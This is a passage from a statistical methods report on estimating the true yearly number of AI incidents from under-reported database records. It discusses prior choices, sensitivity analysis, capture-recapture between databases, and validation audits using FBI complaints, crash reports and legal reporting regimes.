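A flat prior on λ more than doubles the median total, even though it looks neutral. It makes an incident rate between 10,000 and 100,000 ten times as probable as one between 1,000 and 10,000, because the higher range is ten times as wide. A high incident rate fits the 362 records only if the reporting rate is low, so the flat prior also lowers the estimated reporting rate.

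The earlier proof shows by how much. With a prior on λ proportional to 1/λ, integrating over λ left the prior for π unchanged. With a flat prior, the integral is

∫ e^(−πλ) (πλ)^z dλ = z!/π

The posterior for π is therefore proportional to p(π)/π. Dividing by π increases the weight of a 1% rate fivefold relative to a 5% rate. In the worked example, the median reporting rate falls from 5% to 2.0%, although no expert suggested 2.0% and the records contain no evidence for it. More generally, a prior proportional to 1/λ^c multiplies the prior for π by π^(c−1), so c = 2 raises the estimated reporting rate and lowers the estimated total.

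Statisticians have argued about the same choice for the unknown number of trials, N, in a binomial distribution. The two problems are closely linked, because a prior proportional to 1/λ gives the true count y a prior proportional to 1/y:

∫ [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] dλ/λ = (y − 1)!/y! = 1/y

Villa and Walker (2014), in *A cautionary note on using the scale prior for the parameter N*, dispute advice that ecologists should routinely use 1/N as the prior for N. They accept that a flat prior on N is unsuitable when the detection rate is unknown, since the posterior probabilities may not have a finite sum. But they object that 1/N has no probabilistic meaning. They cite a result by Kahn that, with a Beta(a, b) prior on the detection rate, any prior of the form 1/N^c gives a usable posterior if a + c is greater than 1. By that standard, 1/N² and 1/N³ would work as well as 1/N.

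Under Kahn's condition, a flat prior (c = 0) also requires a to be greater than 1, so combining it with the table's Beta(1, 13.5) prior would give no valid posterior. Simulation software might still return a plausible-looking number, because a finite set of draws always has a median. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general rule that, in models of this kind, the posterior for the identified quantity and the prior for the unidentified quantity given the identified one must both be proper probability distributions.

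The choice of prior hardly matters in Villa and Walker's example. Researchers trapped 68 different hares a total of 145 times over six days. The median estimate of the population was 81.5 under the 1/N prior and 81.0 under Villa and Walker's proposed prior, and the two credible intervals were almost identical. Repeated captures of the same hares make it possible to estimate the detection rate, which was about a third. An incident database has no such repeats, so the prior on λ can change the total by a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

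The 1/λ prior is practical here because it leaves the panel's beliefs about reporting unchanged. An analyst who has evidence about exposure and harm per use should replace it with a proper prior on λ. Another option is a prior with an upper limit. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (2026), which estimates a missing number of patients from a single reported count, gives the missing number a truncated negative binomial prior. For voice-clone fraud, the limit could be the number of people who received a voice-clone call. Whichever prior is used, readers need to see the model's estimate of the reporting rate next to the experts' estimate.

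### False entries and clustered reports

Some of the 362 records may be duplicates or describe events that were not AI incidents. If 10% are false, 326 genuine records remain and every figure in the base case falls by 10%. Uncertainty about the false share adds little to the overall uncertainty. If coders check 100 randomly chosen records and find 10 false ones, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%. Correcting for it would therefore lower the estimate by 5% to 18%, a small range next to a 21-fold credible interval.

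False entries inflate the estimate much more in a poorly reported stratum. In the earlier chatbot example, 10 records of minor harm implied 10,000 incidents, so three false records would have added 3,000 incidents that never happened. The analyst should check every record in such strata instead of a sample.

When software sorts the records, the model that produces the estimate needs to correct for the software's errors. *Towards Automated Animal Density Estimation with Acoustic Spatial Capture-Recapture* (2023) tested several such corrections for surveys in which a program detects animal calls and sometimes reports one that did not occur. The simplest correction cut the bias in the estimated density from 17% to 4%, but it needed a separate set of labelled recordings to measure the uncertainty. The best one treated each detection as real with a probability based on the program's confidence.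 Its bias was negligible, but it nearly doubled the computing time. An analyst could do the same with a language model's confidence that a news story describes an AI incident, after checking that confidence against human coders' judgments.

Clustered reporting widens the interval but doesn't change the median. The row in the table uses the same mild clustering as the earlier example, a random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.46 on the log-odds scale. If the analyst otherwise knew that the rate was 5%, this deviation would widen the interval from 6,600–7,900 to about 3,600–15,000. Because the panel's uncertainty is much larger, adding the deviation to it only widens the interval from 1,700–36,000 to 1,500–42,000.

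A wider interval may not be enough to account for correlated reports. Bradshaw and Blei's simulations produced overestimates at correlations of only 0.05 and 0.10, and also when assaults entered the record in pairs.

Of the 119 assaults reported at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in 2017, 104 involved the same victim and perpetrator. Bradshaw and Blei counted those 104 as one, because a single decision to come forward probably led to all of the reports. At a reporting rate of 20%, the original 119 reports would imply 595 assaults, and the adjusted count of 16 would imply 80. Neither estimate is quite right, since the 104 assaults were real. It is safer to add such cases to the total without scaling them up.

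Under the 1/λ prior, clustering in the harms themselves does not change the estimated total. A bad year multiplies λ by some factor, and a prior proportional to 1/λ keeps the same form when λ is multiplied by a constant. The negative binomial model still matters when estimating the underlying rate, comparing years, or using an informative prior on λ.

### How wrong the prior can be

Stoner and colleagues used their simulation of 100 areas, with a true reporting rate of 50%, to test how much error in the prior their model could tolerate. One covariate and a spatial pattern determined how many events happened in each area, and a second covariate determined how many were reported. The model received only a substitute for the second covariate, and the two had a correlation of 0.6.

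They then refitted the model repeatedly, changing the mean and standard deviation of the prior for β0 each time. They judged each fit by its coverage, the share of the 100 true counts that fell inside their 95% prediction intervals. Coverage was good when the prior was either centred near the truth or wide, but fell when the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. They therefore widened the tuberculosis prior, as described earlier.

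An error in the prior matters more with AI incident data. Reporting rates in the simulation were high enough for the records to correct part of such an error, but at rates of a few percent the records correct almost none of it. Suppose that the panel centres its prior on 5%, that kinds of harm vary around β0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that every kind has enough records to make chance variation negligible. The table shows roughly what share of kinds would then have a true count inside their 95% interval.

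| Actual rate for a typical kind of harm | Prior standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 2.5% | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 30% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 37% | 93% |

If the panel says 5% and the true figure is 1%, most of the intervals produced with a standard deviation of 0.5 miss the true value. With a standard deviation of 1, the intervals are fairly reliable when the true figure is 1%, but not when it is 0.5%. The intervals that miss also err in the same direction, because every kind of harm shares the same β0.

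Stoner and colleagues describe a trade-off between precise predictions and the risk of systematic bias from an overly strong prior. A wide prior is better for AI incidents, because an unnecessarily wide interval does less harm than one that excludes the true number and can mislead everyone who relies on it.

### Why a good fit does not confirm the reporting rate

Analysts normally test a Bayesian model with a posterior predictive check, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison. For under-reported counts, this tests only πλ, the product of the reporting rate and the incident rate. A model with ten times the incidents and a tenth of the reporting rate gives the same distribution of simulated records, so the check can't distinguish it from the original model.

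The tuberculosis model's 99.6% coverage, for example, was for recorded cases only. Its other checks were also limited to recorded cases. They showed that the model reproduced the mean and variance of the counts and that its posterior predictions were far more precise than its prior ones. Coverage was probably so far above 95% partly because the model gave each region and year a random effect, which let it fit each count closely.

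Testing on new data is stricter but does not solve the problem. Bradshaw and Blei held out about 20% of their records, fitted the model to the rest and simulated 10,000 versions of the missing part. Of the held-out records, 42.1% showed no reported assaults, and the simulations gave between 38% and 44%. The simulations also matched the totals and the year-to-year variation within colleges. This is good evidence that the model describes reported assaults. But the held-out records are under-reported too, so a model with half the reporting rate and twice the assaults would have matched them about as well.

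These checks are still useful because they can expose clustering, surplus zeros or a badly chosen covariate. *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier work found Poisson and binomial models of animal numbers to be substantially biased when data are sparse, and sensitive to wrong assumptions, particularly when the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. A model that fails the checks should be revised, but passing them does not justify narrowing the interval for the total.

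The analyst should also check that the simulation has converged. Stoner and colleagues started their chains from different values and compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. A ratio well above 1 means that the chains have not yet converged to the same distribution, and theirs was below 1.05 for every regression coefficient and variance parameter. *The Bayesian Way* lists chains that fail to converge, and posteriors that are wide or have several peaks, as signs that the data do not identify a quantity. But chains can also converge when the data do not identify a quantity. With a proper prior on β0, they can converge to a posterior that is just a copy of the prior.

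### Showing how much depends on the prior

The simplest way to show that the posterior for β0 copies its prior is to plot both on the same axes. In the base case the two curves coincide, which shows that the records added nothing about the reporting rate. With a flat prior on λ, the posterior would sit one unit to the left, and that shift could easily be mistaken for information from the records. When the curves differ, the analyst has to find out why. The cause could be the prior on λ, the bend in the logistic curve, or a covariate in the wrong equation.

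A second plot should show the prior and posterior for πλ. The posterior is far narrower there, because the records determine this product to within about 10%.

An automatic sensitivity test helps when a model has dozens of unknown quantities. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose raising the prior to a power α close to 1 and measuring how far the posterior moves. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, raising it to the power α divides the standard deviation by √α and leaves the mean unchanged. They do the same to the likelihood, the part of the model that carries the data, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations.

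The method reweights the existing draws, so the model does not have to be fitted again. Each draw gets a weight equal to its prior density raised to the power α − 1, and the weighted draws approximate the new posterior. The method measures how far the posterior moves on a scale from 0 to 1, and the suggested threshold for a warning is a sensitivity of 0.05 per doubling of α. For a bell-shaped posterior, that is about the same as moving the mean by 0.3 standard deviations or changing the standard deviation by 30%.

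The combination of the two results indicates the cause:

- **Sensitive to the likelihood only.** The data dominate. The product πλ should look like this.
- **Sensitive to both.** The prior and the data may conflict, as when a panel's guesses about λ and π together predict 20 records and the database holds 80.
- **Sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood.** The data contain little information about the quantity. β0 should look like this.

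In the base case, the standard deviation of β0 changes by about a third for each doubling of α, just enough to trigger a warning. Setting α to 0.5 widens the interval for the total to 1,000–70,000, and setting it to 2 narrows it to 2,500–22,000. Strengthening or weakening the likelihood does not affect β0.

Power-scaling cannot test two choices of prior, so the analyst has to test them by hand. It cannot move the centre of a normal prior, and the centre has the largest effect in the sensitivity table. It also leaves flat priors unchanged. A prior proportional to 1/λ is flat in log λ, so a model written in terms of log λ would show no sensitivity to it, even though replacing it can more than double the total. In a model with random effects, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, such as those on β0 and on the spread of the random effects, because scaling the random effects as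 well would count the same change twice.

Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. Doing so for β0 would be a serious mistake, because the panel chose an informative prior to provide information that the data could not. A warning is therefore expected and belongs in the published report.

### The rate at which a conclusion reverses

A decision may depend less on the whole interval than on whether the total exceeds one threshold within it. Suppose a regulator would create a mandatory reporting scheme if there were more than 5,000 incidents a year. With 362 records, the total exceeds 5,000 when the reporting rate is below 362/5,000, or 7.2%. The regulator then only has to judge whether the database contains less than 7.2% of incidents.

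The next table gives the reversal point for three thresholds and the probability that the true count exceeds each threshold under four priors for the reporting rate.

| Threshold | Reversal point | Centre 5%, SD 1 | Centre 5%, SD 1.5 | Centre 1%, SD 1 | Centre 20%, SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 99% | 94% | Over 99% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 7.2% | 65% | 60% | 98% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 1.8% | 15% | 24% | 73% | 0.5% |

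The claim that more than 1,000 incidents happened holds up fairly well under every prior in the table. Someone who denies it has to argue that a database of news stories submitted by volunteers captures over a third of all AI incidents. The claim about 5,000 depends entirely on which expert is right, so the regulator should either seek better evidence or choose a policy that makes sense whether the true number is above or below 5,000.

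The reversal point does not depend on the prior for π, so people who reject the panel's judgement can still use it. It does depend on the records, and if 10% of them are false, the reversal point for 5,000 incidents falls from 7.2% to 6.5%. Where reporting rates differ between kinds of harm, the 7.2% is the overall share of incidents that reach the database, which is usually lower than the reporting rate for a typical kind of harm.

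### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range exceeds a factor of 100. They regard abstaining as a valid finding because it shows that current evidence cannot support even a rough figure.

The team gave no estimate for several of their own cases. One was wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. Fewer than ten cases were documented each year, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches over several years. The team gave no estimate because those numbers are four orders of magnitude apart and nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police. Another case was AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded breaches at such firms had fallen from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches across the whole financial sector had risen from 927 to 1,300. The team attributed the fall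 to noise and to changes in who supplied the data.

The base case passes the test because its 90% interval spans a factor of 21. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the result depends on which interval the analyst treats as "plausible". The 90% interval spans a factor of 86 and passes, but the 95% interval runs from about 720 to 130,000, a factor of 180, and fails. The analyst therefore has to choose the interval in advance and state it in the written specification.

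A more serious weakness of a limit on width is that it rewards overconfidence, because a panel that admits how little it knows gets no estimate but could get one by giving a narrow prior. Applying the limit to the combined range from all defensible priors removes much of this incentive. If some experts favour a prior centred on 1% and others one centred on 20%, the combined range in the sensitivity table runs from 640 to 186,000, a factor of 290, and the analyst should not publish a single total.

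The factor of 100 is also a convention. A range of 2,000 to 300,000 would fail the test but would still show that there were more than 1,000 incidents. The base case passes, but it does not show whether there were more than 5,000. The limit is most useful for deciding whether to publish a headline number. An analyst who abstains from publishing one can still report the cleaned count as a lower bound, along with the reversal points.

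### What to disclose

Mengesha and colleagues asked 44 people who work on AI risk whether they would use published results of this kind, and 42 said they would if they could trust them. Trust would require a transparent and reproducible method, clear rules for inclusion, open acknowledgement of reporting bias and missing data, and consistency over time. For an estimate from this model, that means publishing at least the following:

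- **The count.** Give the database, the snapshot date, the number of records before and after cleaning, and the written specification with any later changes.
- **The expert evidence.** Publish everything listed in the last step of the elicitation, including the final prior for β0.
- **The prior on λ.** State it, and compare the reporting rate in the posterior with the one the experts gave.
- **The model.** Give the equations, the strata and the covariates in each equation, explain how the model handles clustered reports, and share the code.
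- **The result.** Report the median and interval for each stratum as well as for the total, and say roughly how much of the width comes from the prior.
- **The alternatives.** Include the sensitivity table, with the results of every rival prior and every version of the model that the analyst ran, including those that gave unwelcome answers.
- **The checks.** Say that they tested recorded counts only.
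- **The reversal points.** Give one for each decision the estimate is meant to inform.
- **The rule for abstaining.** Give the limit, the interval it applies to and the date on which the analyst set it.

The headline should state its main condition. For the worked example, it could read: "The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025. If that is between 1% and 21% of all incidents, which our panel considers 90% likely, the true number was between about 1,700 and 36,000."

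## Replacing judgement with validation data

The worked example's interval, 1,700 to 36,000, is wide almost entirely because the panel is uncertain about the reporting rate. An audit can replace much of the panel's judgement with data. Auditors find a sample of real incidents without using the news or the database, then check how many the database contains. The audit results below are invented.

### An audit of 200 incidents

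Suppose auditors find 200 incidents that fit the written specification, and 10 of them are in the AIID. The number of matches follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and probability π. This distribution does not depend on the incident rate λ, so the audit alone identifies π. The recorded count identifies the product πλ, and dividing it by π gives λ.

1. Start from a weak prior for π, such as Beta(0.5, 0.5), which lets the data dominate.
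2. Add the 10 matches to the first number and the 190 other incidents to the second. The posterior is Beta(10.5, 190.5).
3. Read off the 95% interval for π, which runs from about 2.6% to 8.7%.
4. Divide the 362 records by each limit. The total is between about 4,200 and 14,000.

The top of this range is 3.3 times the bottom, compared with 37 times for the 95% range based on the panel's prior alone.

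The audit would also resolve most of the disagreement between experts. A prior centred on 1% gave a median total of 36,000, and one centred on 20% gave 1,800. After the audit, these totals would be roughly 8,700 and 6,500.

The precision depends mainly on the number of matches. If the reporting rate were 1%, 200 incidents would produce about two matches, and the interval for π would run from 0.2% to 3.2%. The auditors would need 1,000 incidents to expect ten matches. An audit without any matches is still useful. If none of 200 incidents matched, there would be a 95% probability that the reporting rate is below about 1.5%, so 362 records would imply at least 24,000 incidents.

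### When the sample is too newsworthy

The calculation assumes that auditors are as likely to find an unrecorded incident as a recorded one. If they are r times as likely to find a recorded one, then

odds of a match in the audit = r × true odds of being recorded

In the example, the odds of a match are 10/190, or 0.053. If r is 3, the true odds are 0.0175, the reporting rate is 1.7%, and the total is about 21,000 instead of 7,240. That total is well outside the audit's 95% interval, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

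Auditors who look for incidents in court filings would probably oversample those that made the news, because lawsuits attract journalists. A random sample of a bank's fraud files would reduce this bias, since the bank opens a file whether or not the case is publicized. It would still leave out victims who never contacted the bank, who are probably the least likely to appear in the news.

Matching errors also bias the result. Newspapers often withhold a victim's name, so auditors may not realise that a case in the bank's files is the same as one in the database. If they missed three of the ten matches, the estimated rate would fall to 3.5% and the estimated total would rise by 43%. Trout and colleagues looked for duplicates in a list of AI court cases by comparing the jurisdiction, the facts and the underlying events. Auditors could use similar checks.

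### Complete counts and known totals

Sometimes an analyst can get a complete count for one stratum, such as every case of a certain harm in one city. Stoner and colleagues show how to add complete counts to the model by setting the reporting rate to 1 in those strata. The incident rate there can then be estimated directly, and the shared covariate effects help estimate it in the other strata. If a fully counted region had 400 incidents, a similar region with 20 records would have a reporting rate of about 5%.

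In tests on simulated data, a tighter prior for β0 reduced the error in the estimated true counts, but increasing the share of areas with complete counts reduced it more. The researchers concluded that complete counts are worth using wherever they are available, and that only a validation study could be considered less subjective than an expert prior.

The simulation generated every area from the same equations, but a real city that counts every AI harm is probably unusual in other ways too. If harm were twice as common there as the covariates suggest, the model would overestimate harm elsewhere and halve the estimated reporting rates. The analyst can avoid this by also using the database's own count for the city. If the database holds 12 of the city's 400 incidents, the reporting rate there is 3%, however common the harm is. Applying that rate elsewhere still assumes that reporting in the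 city is typical.

Brennan and colleagues tested the model on two examples where they knew the true totals. They treated cases that led to a hospital stay as the "reported" ones, fitted the model to those alone, and compared its estimates with the total that included outpatients.

The first case was injuries from violence in the United States between 1993 and 2012. The estimated reporting rate was too high for both sexes, perhaps because the team had pulled it towards 50% to stabilise the model. The 90% intervals for the rate covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The estimated injury rates were still reasonable, and fitted the true totals significantly better than those from a model that ignored under-reporting.

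The second case was diabetes care in 2019, where only about 1% of visits were hospital stays. The team pulled the model's average reporting rate towards this true figure. The table compares three models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit in which lower is better.

| Model of total diabetes visits | AIC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the true totals | 450 |
| Fitted to hospital stays, corrected for under-reporting | 749 |
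| Fitted to hospital stays, uncorrected | 37,400 |

The corrected model's results were close to those of the model fitted to the true data. But the team had given the corrected model the correct average reporting rate and had chosen the form of its equations by looking at the true data. The diabetes result therefore shows how well the model can work once somebody has measured the reporting rate. The violence result shows that the model cannot reliably estimate that rate from the reported cases.

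### Comparing two databases

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists by looking at their overlap. Suppose database A holds 60 incidents, database B holds 40, and 12 are in both. B then serves as an audit of A. Since A contains 12 of B's 40 incidents, or 30%, its 60 records imply a total of 200. In general,

estimated total = (records in A × records in B) / records in both

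This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Chapman's version corrects for small counts by adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result, which gives 191 here. Together the two databases hold 88 different incidents, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate implies that another 112 are in neither.

The method requires that both databases cover the same kinds of incident in the same period, and that the analyst matches their records correctly. It also requires independence, meaning that an incident's presence in A does not change its chance of being in B. The analyst cannot test this assumption from the data. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reviews the method and names dependence between lists as its known weakness. Estimates are also too low when some cases are easier to capture than others.

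AI incident databases clearly violate it. The AIID and the AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on largely overlapping sources. One database can also be a source for another. A table in the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) appears to credit the AIAAIC with 25 of the AIID's entries, about 4% of the total at the time.

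Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 100 of them. Database A records 60 of those 100 and database B records 50, independently of each other, so 30 are in both. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of incidents the press covered and a tenth of the true total. The estimate would fall below 100 if prominent stories were more likely to enter both databases.

In the example, the comparison still correctly shows that A records 60% of the incidents that the press covers. If the panel estimates the reporting rate as a chain of steps, this figure could replace its judgement about the last step, from publication to the database.

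Theodoro also mentions methods that put a limit on the dependence between lists and give a range instead of a single estimate. One measure of dependence is the odds ratio, the odds of being in B for incidents in A divided by the same odds for incidents not in A. It enters the calculation as follows:

incidents in neither = odds ratio × (only in A × only in B) / in both

With the first pair of databases, an odds ratio of 1 gives 48 × 28 / 12 = 112 missing incidents. An odds ratio of 10 gives 1,120, for a total of about 1,200. However, somebody has to choose the upper limit on the odds ratio, and it is easy to set it too low. The true odds ratio in the press example is 46, so a limit of 10 would exclude it.

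No one seems to have published a count of the incidents that any two of these databases share. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 1,200 entries from the AIID, 1,478 from the AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, but left in the duplicates between databases. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates and reported 2,872 incidents for the AIID and AIAAIC combined.

An analyst who wants to use the overlap between the AIID and the AIAAIC has to match their records one by one, because calculating it from the totals is unreliable. The AIID held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. Adding the AIAAIC's 1,478 and subtracting the merged total of 2,872 gives an overlap of 66, and the formula then gives a total of about 33,000. But these counts come from different dates, and the merged total starts in 2016. If the AIAAIC had added just 200 incidents before the merger, the overlap would be 266 and the estimate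 would fall to about 9,200.

A second list works better when it comes from people who see different incidents. Wei and Heim describe how air-traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the US aviation authority's database of wildlife collisions and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to AIM. If AIM labels the source of each record, analysts could compare the AIID with the AIM records that don't come from news.

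### Surveys, company files and insurance claims

A survey of the general population can reach victims who never reported the harm to any official body. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for victims to report. But the surveys they cite on chatbots measure use, not harm. One from October 2025 found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. Another, from earlier that year, found that 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions. These figures help estimate exposure, but not the reporting rate.

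Surveys work poorly for rare harms because mistaken reports can outnumber real ones. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 adults a year, and 0.5% of everyone else wrongly says it happened to them. A survey of 10,000 adults would find 10 real victims and about 50 false ones, so a simple estimate would be six times too high. Interviewers would need to ask follow-up questions and check documents to tell them apart. They would also need about 200,000 respondents to find 200 real victims for an audit.

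Companies have better records than any survey could provide. McGregor says many collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models. An independent auditor could draw a random sample of complaints, decide which ones describe AI incidents, and look those up in the AIID. The share found there would probably overstate the reporting rate, because people who complain to a company are more likely to talk to a journalist. A company may also refuse the audit for fear of liability.

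Company filings to the US securities regulator are no substitute. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 6,771 of their 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with that regulator. When a registered company was involved, its filings usually described general risks instead of particular events. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

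Hospitals also track harm to patients, but they rarely know which cases involved AI. Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that most electronic health records do not mark the decisions that AI informed. Someone would have to read a sample of patient records to find the relevant cases.

One advantage of insurance claims is that insurers investigate a loss before paying for it. But claims cover only insured losses, and insurers rarely publish them. Coverage may also shrink. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If regulators agree, a fall in claims could simply mean that fewer policies cover AI.

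### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could make a good audit sample, because companies have to file them whether or not journalists cover the incident. The table summarises the main reporting rules, based mostly on Mengesha and colleagues.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with obligations starting in stages | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models | No |
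| California's SB 53 | In effect | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, at a handful of leading developers | No requirement to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No requirement to publish |
| US crash-reporting order | In effect since 2021 | Certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact | Yes |

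Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected incident reporting in the EU to begin that August. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so the start date needs checking, and some providers may not have to report yet. China has a narrower rule, a 2023 regulation that Wei and Heim say requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government. In the United States, McGregor describes a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, that would create a path to federal incident reporting.

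The California and New York laws cover so few companies and such extreme events that they are unlikely to produce 200 reported incidents for an audit. The EU's rules could produce far more. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. An audit based on these reports would measure the reporting rate for the gravest cases, which is probably higher than the rate for less serious ones.

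Confidentiality does not have to prevent such an audit. The analyst needs to know only how many incidents an authority received and how many of them are in the AIID. The authority could match the records itself and publish both numbers without identifying any company or victim.

The crash reports are the only reports that outsiders can match today. Companies must report a crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital, involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck or causes a specified level of property damage. Auditors would have to merge multiple reports of the same crash, but they would then have a direct measurement for driverless cars instead of the rough ratio of totals from the California comparison.

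### The audit to do first

Matching crash reports to the AIID is the easiest audit because both lists are public, and it would be good practice for harder audits. But the evidence on driverless cars is already the strongest, and they probably account for a small part of the hidden total, so this audit would not narrow the overall estimate much.

An audit of deepfake investment fraud would probably be the most useful for the effort involved. Deliberate misuse, which includes fraud, accounts for 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, and the evidence on fraud is very weak. For 2025, the panel's illustrative rate of 5% implied about 420 deepfake investment scams. If only 4.8% of victims complain, the 4,400 FBI complaints would imply about 92,000, more than 200 times as many.

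The audit would take little work because the FBI could look for the AIID's few victims among its own 4,400 complaints, rather than search the AIID for every complaint. Suppose 20 AIID records each describe one identifiable US victim, and the FBI finds 8 of them among its complaints. Then about 40% of victims complain and mention AI, so the total is 4,400 / 0.4 = 11,000. With only 20 victims to check, the 95% interval runs from roughly 7,000 to 21,000. The AIID's reporting rate would be about 0.2%.

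This estimate would probably be too low, because victims who talk to journalists are also more likely to complain to the FBI, and victims who never suspected AI are missing from both lists. Some complaints may wrongly blame AI, which would push the estimate up. The FBI could also search the other investment-fraud complaints from 2025, about 73,000 in total, for AIID victims. Any matches would show how often people report a deepfake scam without mentioning AI.

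After the fraud audit, the next audit should cover a different kind of harm. Suppose β0 has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the values for individual kinds of harm vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. An audit of 200 incidents of a single kind, with 10 matches, would reduce the standard deviation of β0 to about 0.72. Even an unlimited number of incidents of that kind would only reduce it to 0.71, because nobody would know how typical that kind was. If the auditors instead checked 40 incidents of each of five kinds, with about two matches in each, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.48.
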